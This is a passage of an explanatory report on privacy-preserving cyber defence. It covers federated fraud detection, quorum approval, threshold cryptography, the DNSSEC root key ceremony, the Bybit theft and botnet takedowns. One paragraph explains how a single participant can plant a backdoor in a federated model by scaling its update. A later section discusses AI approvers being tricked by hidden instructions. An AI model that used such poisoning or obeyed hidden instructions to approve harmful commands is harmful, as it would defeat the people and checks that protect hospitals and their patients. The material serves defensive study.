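When the banks pooled their data, they encrypted account identifiers and added noise to the payment data. These privacy tools reduced detection only slightly, from about 80% to 75%. The BIS had hoped to keep all the data encrypted while the model processed it, using a technique called homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted data was too large even for machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory.

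Federated learning did less well than the headline figures suggest. The BIS says that joint monitoring could find up to three times as many launderers, but the comparison is between machine learning on shared information and fixed rules at separate banks. Much of the improvement came from replacing the rules. Federated learning and machine learning at each bank alone both reduced false alarms by about 40%, which suggests that federation added nothing on this measure. Its gain in detection is unclear. In the detailed results, it found slightly under 70% of launderers, but according to the summary it found twice as many as the rules did, which would be nearer 50%.

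Federated learning struggles to detect money laundering because launderers move money through several banks so that each one sees only a small part of the chain. The banks can train a shared model to recognize suspicious payments, but each bank still applies it only to its own payments. The BIS found that this approach improved detection within each bank but could miss the links between launderers. An intruder who moves from a supplier's network to a hospital's would be hard to detect for the same reason.

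Aurora's data was artificial, and its designers assumed that launderers would not change their methods. Real launderers would change them, so all these detection rates are probably too high, though the ranking may be more reliable.

Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a similar trial with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. The banks trained locally and sent their updates to a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. The federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as models trained on one bank's data. This comparison tests federation better than a comparison with fixed rules, but Swift's announcement doesn't include a result for pooled data or the underlying detection rates. Doubling detection from 5% to 10% would be much less useful than doubling it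 from 40% to 80%. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

Studies that report only accuracy can be misleading. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) describes a money-laundering study in which a federated model performed about as well as a centralised one, and advises caution about the result. The centralised model's accuracy was apparently 99%. If one transaction in 1,000 is criminal, a model that approves every transaction is 99.9% accurate but detects no crime, so two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many criminal transactions they detect.

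Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data so that AI can find scams that one bank might miss, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). The country's central bank plans to start a study of a shared detection system in 2027. If that study also tested a federated version on the same data, it would show how the two approaches compare on real transactions, which tests on artificial data can't show.

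### Bad contributions and unlike data

An attacker can corrupt a shared model through just one of the organisations that train it. If 100 hospitals contribute and the server averages their updates, each has 1% of the influence. But an intruder who controls one hospital's update can multiply it by 100 to cancel the averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) and showed that a single attacker, taking part in a single round of training, could plant a back door that immediately worked every time in their tests. In a security model, the back door could work like a secret loyalty and let the attacker's malware through.

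Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server, so the server can't reject unusually large ones. Each hospital can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is below an agreed size without revealing anything else about it. The attacker then has to use small changes over many rounds, which is slower but may still work.

Another defence is to replace the average with the median, so that one extreme contribution has little effect. But the first hospital to suffer a new attack also contributes an extreme value. If it reports 50 alerts and 99 others report none, the median is zero.

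Honest contributions can also conflict. Normal traffic at a children's hospital looks very different from normal traffic at a power company, and a model that averages what it learned from both may suit neither. Zhao and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), where each device had examples of only one category. Accuracy fell by as much as 55%. On a standard set of small photographs, they raised accuracy by 30% by giving every device the same shared sample, equal to 5% of the data. Hospitals might similarly share synthetic or carefully cleaned logs, though the gain could be quite different for network attacks.

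Definitions vary as well. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) says that the American payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement about what it means. If one bank records a scam when the customer complains and another only when an investigator confirms it, their counts don't measure the same thing. Pooling the raw data would not remove the disagreement, but it would at least let analysts find it in the records.

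### Investigating an alert nobody can see in full

A total of 11 alerts is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which hospitals the alerts came from. The server can send the total to all three hospitals with a request to check. A and C will find their alerts, and B will waste some time. The wasted time is small with three hospitals but would be large with a thousand.

Then somebody has to decide whether A's 4 alerts and C's 7 have the same cause. That usually requires details, such as the exact times and the commands the intruder typed. The hospitals can agree in advance to release certain records when an alarm meets a set standard. Otherwise the intruder may steal the data while lawyers are still discussing the request.

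The delay grows when investigators have to trace an intruder through several organisations in turn. If six organisations each take half an hour to approve a request, investigators who already know all six can ask them at the same time and wait half an hour. But if they need each organisation's records to identify the next, they will wait three hours. Each organisation can isolate its own infected machines in the meantime, so the delay hinders the search for the source more than it hinders local containment.

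In Aurora, the BIS did not assume whether a central body or the individual banks would receive the findings, and it listed liability and the role of public agencies among the issues still to settle. A bank that freezes an innocent customer's account because of a model's score may not be able to explain the decision if most of the evidence belongs to other banks.

### Who controls the questions?

All these methods help enforce a rule about who may learn what. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call the general idea structured transparency, a term they credit to Drexler. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without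 revealing what is inside.

They divide the task into five parts:

- **Input privacy** means that people can process data without seeing it, as with secure aggregation.
- **Output privacy** means that the recipient can't work backwards from the answer to the data, which is the purpose of differential privacy.
- **Input verification** confirms that the data comes from a trusted source or has some other required property.
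- **Output verification** confirms that the agreed calculation, and not some other one, produced the answer.
- **Flow governance** determines who can change the rules.

An overseer who inspects sensitive data becomes another person who can misuse it. Trask and colleagues argue that, with better tools, an auditor could instead check that a system ran the approved tests correctly and learn only the results. This would be safer than giving the auditor a copy of all the data, but proving that the system ran an approved search doesn't show that anyone should have approved it.

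In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler describes AI systems that would work inside a sealed boundary. They could search rich sources of information and follow any clue, but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions, each about a particular case. Strong evidence of a serious threat would unlock more information, and sensitive steps could require several parties to agree. Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, could fail in more ways and would have to earn people's trust.

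Drexler's proposal addresses two weaknesses of federated detection. The AI could find a chain that runs through several organisations, and it could notice a single rare event without revealing the innocent ones. But one system would have access to the raw data. If an intruder gets through the boundary, or the AI reports something it shouldn't, the harm could be as great as with any central database. The design therefore does more to prevent misuse by investigators than to prevent capture.

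His limit on the number of questions would have stopped some past abuses. At 100 names a day, the FBI analyst who searched for 19,000 campaign donors would have needed more than six months. But the limit has to count the people each question exposes, because a single question such as "Who has emailed this journalist?" can expose many. Under the old telephone programme, one starting number could lead to a million people.

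The definition of a threat matters even more. A controller that can add patterns to the list of things the AI reports can add the habits of a protest movement. The system will then find the protesters, even while the cryptography fully protects everyone else's privacy. Trask and colleagues recognise this danger and say one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal.

The agency that receives the answers should therefore not be able to approve its own questions. It could propose them to a body that represents the hospitals and the people in their records, and each hospital's software could refuse any question without that body's signature. Publishing the approved questions would let outsiders object but would also help attackers evade detection, so the body might publish the sensitive ones after a delay. Large hospitals could examine a question themselves before answering it, but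 a small clinic would have to rely on the body's judgement because none of its staff could tell a search for malware from a search for its patients.

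## Can requiring several approvals prevent misuse without costing too much time?

Quorum approval requires *k* of *n* authorised parties to agree before an action goes ahead. In a simple case, a hospital's software answers an agency's question only when an independent body has signed it, so two parties must agree before the agency learns anything. The rule can also cover commands. A hospital's endpoint agents might erase a laptop only after two of three named people had approved. This could delay the response to an intruder if two of the three are asleep.

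### Always and never

Armed forces with nuclear weapons have an extreme version of this problem. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes what insiders call the always/never rule, which requires that a weapon always detonate when the president orders it and never otherwise. The chance of an accidental detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash or fire.

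Nobody can assign a number like that to people, so the department uses a two-person rule. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, at least two certified people who understand the task must be present. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action, so a guard who doesn't understand a technician's work can't serve as the second person.

A permissive action link (PAL) builds a similar rule into the weapon, which won't arm until somebody enters the right code. Around 1960, American inspectors at an airfield in Germany found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry to stop him from taking off. If the weapons had been fitted with PALs, the pilot could have stolen them but not used them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes PALs that require two different codes to be entered at about the same time, so nobody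 can arm a weapon alone.

Commanders at first resisted the locks on nuclear weapons because a lock could also block an authorized launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the unlock code at American missile silos was eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denies. Whether or not he was right, people who fear delay have a motive to quietly disable an approval rule, so somebody else should check that it still works.

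The nuclear rules restrain crews and thieves but not the president, who has sole authority to order the weapons' use. A national cyber defence with the same rules would stop a rogue administrator from disconnecting hospitals, but not a minister who could order both approvers to agree. Preventing misuse from the top requires approvers who work for people the minister can't dismiss.

Some of the weapons also disable themselves automatically, by destroying their own critical parts if anyone tampers with them. But starting a weapon requires a person to enter a signal that shows human intent, which designers are not allowed to store inside the weapon.

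### Splitting a key

Whoever runs a console may be able to switch off its approval rule, but cryptography can make this harder. For example, each agent might obey an erase command only if the command carries a valid digital signature, a number that takes a secret key to compute but that anyone can check. If three people each hold part of the key, none of them can issue the command alone.

Shamir (1979) showed in *How to Share a Secret* how to divide a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. Doing the same with padlocks is impractical. If eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can, every group of five must face at least one lock it can't open. The cabinet therefore needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

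Shamir used curves instead. Two points fix a straight line and one point doesn't, which is all that a 2-of-3 scheme needs. Let the secret be 5, and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*.

The three holders receive *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 and *f*(3) = 14. Any two of them can find the slope and follow the line back to *x* = 0:

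- Holders 1 and 2 get a slope of 11 − 8 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.
- Holders 1 and 3 get (14 − 8)/2 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.
- Holders 2 and 3 get 14 − 11 = 3, and 11 − 2 × 3 = 5.

Holder 1, acting alone, knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, so all 17 remain equally likely. For example, a secret of 10 would need a slope of 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves 8. For larger values of *k*, the dealer uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine, and real systems use a prime far larger than 17.

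The drawback is that using the key requires reassembling it on one computer, and an intruder on that computer could then sign anything. Threshold signatures avoid this problem by letting the holders sign "without ever reconstructing the keys" (ICMC, *Threshold Cryptography*, 2026).

In a simplified version of one common kind of signature, the signer computes *r* + *c* × *s*, where *s* is the secret key, *r* is a random number used once, and *c* comes from the message. Holders 1 and 2 could recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, but they don't need to do so to sign. Suppose *c* is 4 and the holders choose random numbers 6 and 9.

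- Holder 1 sends 6 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 70, which leaves 2.
- Holder 2 sends 9 − 4 × 11 = −35, which leaves 16.

The two parts add up to 18, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Someone with the whole key, 5, would have computed 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which also leaves 1. The signature is the same, but no computer ever held the whole key, and the random numbers hide each holder's share.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies a full version, with extra steps to stop a dishonest participant from forging signatures. Standards are still developing. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited submissions in January, and NIST, the US standards agency, scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October.

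A threshold key, which can sign an action only when enough keyholders approve, protects the hospital only while its agents keep checking for the signature, so any update that could remove the check should need approval from the same quorum.

### The root key ceremony

The internet already depends on a quorum. The domain name system (DNS) turns names, such as a hospital's web address, into numerical addresses. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, add signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. A higher key authenticates each signing key, in a chain that leads up to a single root key.

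IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the root key. The officers come from separate organisations, none affiliated with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, or Verisign, the company that signs the root's everyday records. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares, which outsiders also hold. The higher threshold makes sense because a group that could rebuild that key in secret might be able to copy the root key. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

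The policy also sets the PIN on every officer's smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it. It relies for protection on the guarded building, the locked boxes and the other officers rather than on a secret PIN.

IANA must be able to hold a signing ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be far too slow for fighting an intruder. The delay is workable because the quorum makes very few decisions. In effect, it authorises Verisign to do a fixed task quickly for a limited time. The root key signs only the keys that Verisign uses for daily work, and one ceremony normally covers three months. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so Verisign can't keep using an old one.

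The ceremonies ran into trouble twice in 2020. In February, Davies (2020) announced in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that a malfunction had left one of the safes inaccessible. Davies later reported that staff had opened it, and the ceremony took place about three days late. Then the pandemic stopped people from travelling. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that ICANN's board had warned of a high risk of widespread outages if nobody could hold the next ceremony.

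One option was to use the officers' credentials in their absence, either by asking them to send in their safe-deposit box keys or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the outside representatives. ICANN chose to ask for the keys. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that staff would stand in for four representatives who had sent theirs in. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the ceremony, which IANA broadcast live, signed three quarters' worth of keys at once so that nobody would need to travel again soon.

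This was probably the right decision, since the representatives agreed to it and anyone could watch. But for one day, the staff held the keys of the outsiders who were there to check them. A government that wanted to bypass a quorum would look first at its emergency procedure.

Replacing a threshold key can also take longer than a hospital could wait if its key had leaked. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026, 21 months after publishing it in January 2025. ICANN was still looking into reports that some systems had been affected.

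### A second administrator

Companies can use a much simpler quorum by requiring a second administrator's approval, as CISA urged after the Stryker attack. Microsoft Intune can require this approval for changes to applications, scripts, settings and administrators' own permissions, as well as for wiping devices.

Intune requires approval from a second account but doesn't check that a different person controls it. An intruder who can create an administrator account, as the one at Stryker reportedly did, may be able to create an approver account too. Companies therefore need to require a second approval for adding approvers, including in the separate Microsoft service that manages accounts.

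### How many approvers?

A stricter quorum makes false actions rarer but missed actions more common. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed this trade-off for committees that accept or reject projects. If each of *n* members independently approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* approve is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *j*) × *p*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>.

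Suppose each approver approves 1% of bad requests and withholds approval from 10% of good ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a bad request succeeds if at least two approvers approve it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. A good request fails if at least two withhold approval, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

| Rule | False actions | Missed actions |
|---|---|---|
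| One person | 1% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three people leads to fewer false actions than relying on one person, and it blocks fewer of the actions the hospital needs. A 3-of-5 rule reduces both errors further but takes more people's time. Unanimity makes false actions about 300 times rarer than a 2-of-3 rule does, but it blocks more than a quarter of needed actions.

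Whether unanimity is worth this depends on a ratio that Sah and Stiglitz call β. Its numerator is the share of requests that are bad times the harm of approving one, and its denominator is the share that are good times the loss from refusing one. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 prevents 0.0297 percentage points of false actions and adds 24.3 points of missed ones, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 818. If half the requests are bad, a false action has to do more than 800 times as much harm as a missed one. Unanimity might be justified for erasing every laptop in the hospital, but it would not be for isolating one server.

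The formula assumes that the approvers share the same aims. A corrupt approver says yes to every bad request from an accomplice, so under a 2-of-3 rule only one of the two honest approvers has to approve by mistake. This raises the chance of a false action from 0.03% to about 2%. Under a 3-of-5 rule with one corrupt approver, the chance is only 0.06%.

Careless approvers do more damage. If tired approvers each wrongly approve 20% of bad requests, a 2-of-3 rule lets through about 10% of them, ten times as many as one careful person would. People may also pay less attention when they know that others are checking. A hospital should therefore send its approvers few requests and occasionally include a fake one to test whether they are reading them.

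### Approving the wrong thing

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required at least three people to sign any transfer from its cold wallet, which holds funds offline. On 21 February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from it with genuine signatures. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what happened:

1. The thieves got into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose web application Bybit used to collect signatures, and altered the application's code. It went on working normally for everyone else.
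2. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer, the altered code swapped in a different instruction, which would replace the program that controlled the wallet.
3. After the signer approved, the code put the details of the original transfer back, so the next signer also saw a routine request.
4. Once they had enough signatures, the thieves submitted the instruction themselves. Their own program now controlled the wallet, and they emptied it.

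Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the transfer shown on the screen was an ordinary top-up of the exchange's online wallet.

If three signers each had an independent 1% chance of approving a bad request, all three would approve one in a million. But Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page, so the thieves had to compromise only one program, and a fourth or fifth signer would probably have approved too. The signers' own devices may have displayed the real instruction, but mostly as long strings of letters and digits. One field showed an unusual type of operation, though Bybit had approved that type before. Few people could have spotted the difference, so the signers did not meet the military's standard that each person must be able to detect a wrong action.

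Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only ordinary transfers, and devices that display instructions in readable form. A hospital could apply the second idea to its console. Each approver's phone would use software from a source other than the console's vendor to decode the signed command and display "erase 5,000 laptops".

### Losing a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research had the opposite failure later that year. Heise online's *WTF* reports that its members voted online for a month to fill seven positions. Three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his part, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). Nobody could read the result, so the association annulled the election.

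The IACR chose a 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or settle the outcome. It switched to 2-of-3 for the new election, which ran from 21 November to 20 December, according to DIGIT. Readers of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that this allows the collusion that the old rule prevented.

A 3-of-5 rule, which lets any three of five trustees count the votes, would have protected against both lost keys and collusion. If each trustee has an independent 2% chance of losing a key, the association can't count the votes about 5.9% of the time with 3-of-3, 0.12% with 2-of-3, and 0.008% with 3-of-5. With 3-of-5, three trustees would still have to collude to misuse their keys. Finding two more trustees takes much less work than running an election again.

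The association lost a month, but a hospital that discovers a missing key during an attack could suffer more serious harm. Hospitals should therefore take a yearly inventory, as IANA does, or preferably have their approvers sign a harmless test command every week.

### What does waiting cost?

If an intrusion doubles every ten minutes, a delay of *t* minutes multiplies the damage by

2<sup>*t*/10</sup>.

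A 15-minute approval multiplies it by about 2.8, and an hour's delay by 64.

The hospital can reduce the delay by asking all the approvers at once and not requiring every one of them to approve. Suppose 20 laptops are infected when the alarm sounds, and three approvers would take 5, 15 and 40 minutes to answer. If the hospital asks them all at once and needs two approvals, it can act after 15 minutes, when about 57 laptops are infected. If it needs all three, it waits 40 minutes, and the number reaches 320. Asking all three in turn takes an hour, and the number reaches 1,280. Sah and Stiglitz similarly find that committees whose members judge at the same time lose the least to delay, while a chain of superiors loses the most.

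Even the fastest of these loses 37 laptops that an immediate response would have saved. The usual solution is to let the agent take small, reversible actions at once and require a quorum for everything else. The hospital's agent would isolate the 20 laptops within seconds, then ask the approvers whether to erase them. If it had missed two other compromised laptops, there would be about six by the time the approvers decided.

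The quorum can still approve fast actions in advance, much as CISA advises organisations to prepare their containment measures. Three of five approvers might sign a standing order that lets the agent isolate up to 50 laptops an hour, for up to four hours each, but never a drug pump. After four hours the laptop reconnects unless the approvers renew the order. Reconnecting by default suits a nurse's laptop but would be a poor choice for a server that an intruder is still attacking, so the hospital has to decide separately for each kind of machine what happens if the approvers don't respond.

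Advance approval is easier for ICANN than for a hospital. When the 2020 ceremony signed three quarters' worth of keys in advance, everyone knew exactly what they were signing. A hospital doesn't know what the next attack will look like, so it can only approve categories of action. A narrow standing order may not cover a new kind of attack, but a broad one gives the AI back much of the authority that the quorum was supposed to limit.

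Deciding which actions count as reversible also takes care. A disconnected laptop can be reconnected, but by then a doctor may have spent an hour unable to read a patient's allergies. Searching the staff's email changes nothing on any machine, but whoever reads the email can't be made to forget it. If the aim is to prevent misuse, such searches should require a quorum's approval, as erasing disks does.

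Some attacks are too fast even for this arrangement. A worm that doubles every minute would grow more than 30,000-fold in 15 minutes, enough to infect every vulnerable machine it could reach. To stop it, a hospital has to approve a complete network shutdown in advance or rely on barriers within its network. A pre-approved shutdown is dangerous because anyone who can fake the trigger can close the hospital. Barriers don't create that risk, so they are the better choice where the hospital can afford them.

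### Can an AI be one of the approvers?

An AI approver would answer in seconds, at any hour, and might understand some requests better than people do. For example, a language model can read a 3,000-line script that a tired administrator can't, and could warn that one line deletes the backups.

Much of the benefit doesn't require a language model. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. The policy could have been a single line that allowed only ordinary transfers to known addresses. A fixed rule like this is harder to fool than a model because it can't follow instructions hidden in the request, but it won't block a harmful command that nobody thought to forbid.

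The danger depends on how the hospital counts the AI's vote. If the AI replaces one of the three people in a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker who tricks it into approving everything needs only one of the two remaining people to make a mistake. The chance of a false action then rises to about 2%, the same as with a corrupt approver. If the AI's approval is instead required in addition to that of two of the three people, an attacker who tricks it still needs two people to make a mistake. The chance is then 0.03%, the same as with the three people alone.

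Requiring the AI's approval as well also blocks more legitimate actions. If the AI is as fallible as the people and its errors are independent of theirs, missed actions rise from 2.8% to 12.5%. The hospital can reverse most of this increase by letting the three people overrule the AI when they are unanimous. Missed actions then fall to about 5%, and false actions to 0.0004%. These figures are too optimistic if the AI and the people tend to make the same mistakes, which they will if they all rely on the console's description of the command. The AI should therefore examine the signed command itself instead of that description.

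The hospital can let the AI decide alone on small, reversible actions within a standing order. Only human approvals should count towards the quorum for reading people's messages or cutting off whole organisations. This is partly because an AI may follow hidden instructions, but mainly because people can refuse or expose an improper order, whereas an AI will refuse only as long as whoever controls its updates lets it.

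## Who may act against computers that belong to someone else?

A hospital's approvers can let an agent erase the hospital's own laptops, but they cannot authorise it to erase anyone else's, however many of them agree. Many attacks arrive through a computer whose owner doesn't know that a criminal is using it. If the hospital defends only its own network, the criminal can still use that computer to attack the next victim.

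Many such machines belong to a botnet, a network of computers infected with the same malware and controlled remotely by one operator. The malware regularly contacts a command-and-control server for instructions, often finding the server by looking up a domain name. The operator may use the malware to steal passwords, install ransomware or join a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working.

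A takedown disables or seizes this infrastructure. Defenders have several ways to do it:

- They can seize the domain names, usually by having a registry, which keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, change the entries so that infected computers no longer find the operator's server.
- They can redirect the traffic to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, and use it to learn which addresses are infected and warn the owners.
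- They can seize the command servers.
- They can send a command through the botnet's own channel, telling the malware to stop or delete itself.

Only a command changes anything on the victims' computers, but a defender can do plenty of harm without changing anything on them, as Microsoft found in 2014.

### Seizing names: No-IP

Microsoft began using civil lawsuits against botnets in 2010. It typically sues the unknown operators and asks a judge for control of the domains they use. In a 2014 case, the domains belonged to a legitimate company, No-IP, whose service gives customers a fixed name for a home computer or camera whose internet address changes. Criminals used the service to stay in contact with infected PCs.

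On 26 June a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 of No-IP's domains (Krebs on Security, 2014). Microsoft had told the court that criminals were using more than 18,400 hostnames under those domains. Microsoft was supposed to block those hostnames and let all other traffic through.

Microsoft's servers failed under the load when it took over on 30 June. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), nearly five million hostnames stopped working, which cut off 1.8 million customer websites and devices. That is about 270 unlisted hostnames for each one on Microsoft's list. No-IP found only about 2,000 of the listed hostnames still active, which would make the ratio about 2,500 to one, though No-IP had an interest in a low count.

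No-IP did not know about the case until the order took effect. Microsoft had argued that advance notice would let the botnets' operators escape. EFF replied that this justified keeping the hearing secret from the criminals, but not from No-IP, which could have corrected Microsoft's mistakes. Microsoft had suggested to the court that there might be no innocent hostnames.

Microsoft also accused No-IP of persistently failing to deal with abuse. But Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, told Krebs that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and police. Microsoft returned the domains on 2 and 3 July and accepted in a settlement that No-IP had not been knowingly involved. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users got their service back after nearly a week.

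The seizure did hurt criminals. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky, writing on Securelist (2014), thought it had seriously disrupted many criminal and espionage operations. But they expected those groups to rely more on hacked websites in future, so the benefit may not have lasted much longer than the outage.

### Answering in the operator's place: Coreflood and Sality

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed and helped thieves empty their bank accounts. It kept collecting even when its server didn't answer, so seizing its domains would not have been enough to stop it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* reports that in April 2011 agents seized five command servers and 29 domain names under warrants. A federal court in Connecticut also issued a restraining order that let the government answer infected computers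 in the United States with a command to stop the malware.

The Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit, set up the replacement servers. One researcher who helped with the case told Dark Reading that their software could send only a "stop" command. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the servers had to keep sending it. Owners could opt out, and the government promised not to look at anything stored on their machines.

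Ten days later, the daily number of signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Computers abroad never received the stop command, so the command can't explain the decline there. The government thought antivirus companies had caught up with the malware once it could no longer update itself. Some office computers would also have been off on the last day of the count, which was Good Friday.

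The command was more clearly useful for buying time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had stopped running, its staff could investigate and repair the damage without first stopping thousands of machines from leaking data.

Sality infected more than 11 million devices, Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. The infected machines passed commands to each other, so there was no central server to replace, and each machine kept a list of others to contact. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike exploited those lists to make the network permanently cut the infected machines off from the operator.

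Police in four countries acted against Sality's domains, but CrowdStrike ran the operation against the network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* presents this as joint work with the FBI and others. It does not name a court order that covered CrowdStrike's part, though there may have been one. If there was none, the legal question is difficult, because an infected machine accepts messages from anyone who knows the botnet's protocol, but its owner never agreed to receive them from the criminals or from CrowdStrike.

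### Changing the victim's computer: Emotet, Exchange, PlugX and Gootloader

Emotet spread through spam and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of its servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the botnet.

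Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The Coreflood command had gone only to American computers, but foreign police offered the Emotet file to infected computers in any country. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* attributes the uninstall command that followed on 25 April to Germany's federal police. The command reached roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021). A mistake in the Emotet file could have caused as large an outage as a bad update from a large security vendor. The January file did not remove any other malware that Emotet had already installed.

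That spring the FBI also deleted files from American email servers. Hackers had used flaws in Microsoft Exchange to install web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft published fixes on 2 March, and owners removed thousands of the shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. With a court's permission, the FBI sent a command through each remaining shell from one hacking group that made the server delete only the shell. It did so without the owners' knowledge or consent, as SearchSecurity's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* points out.

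The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) states that the FBI did not fix the flaws or look for other malware during the operation. An intruder could therefore have got back in the same way. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards by email, either directly or through their internet providers. Some owners may have deleted the message, since an unexpected email from someone claiming to be the FBI looks a lot like phishing.

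Operations like this became easier in December 2016, when a change to the federal rules let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI relied on warrants again to delete PlugX, malware that hackers paid by the Chinese government had used for spying. The French company Sekoia discovered the server controlling the malware in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. Sekoia had worked out that the malware would delete itself on command.

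The FBI tested the command to check that it did not affect legitimate functions or collect the contents of files. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The government was able to delay public disclosure until that month, The Record reports. If the command had damaged a computer in August, its owner might have spent months looking for the cause without knowing that the FBI had sent the command.

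In November 2026 the FBI and its partners intervened on a smaller scale against Gootloader, whose operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs. With court authorisation, they removed the malware from over 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites, and seized American domain names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018 and 44 American ransomware victims, who lost about $28.8 million. Cleaning 100 servers is much less intrusive than entering 25,000 PCs, but it leaves the PCs' owners to remove their own infections. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, is helping to find and warn them.

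None of these announcements reports a damaged computer. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the deletions did no damage, since the government that authorised them also wrote the announcements, and an owner whose server crashed might never connect the crash with the FBI.

The government's practice has also changed. In 2011 it asked owners for written consent before uninstalling Coreflood, but ten years later it deleted web shells before telling the owners. It had good reason to act first, because an owner who has missed a month of warnings may never answer a request for consent, and the infected server endangers other people too. But the same argument could justify installing a patch, and then perhaps a permanent security agent. A warrant that names one file and expires on a fixed date helps prevent this gradual expansion of authority.

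### How long do takedowns last?

Several botnets have recovered from takedowns.

| Target | Takedown | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020 | More than 140,000 victims in 11 months |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Back after almost ten months |
| DDoS-for-hire sites | December 2022 | Attacks recovered within about six weeks |
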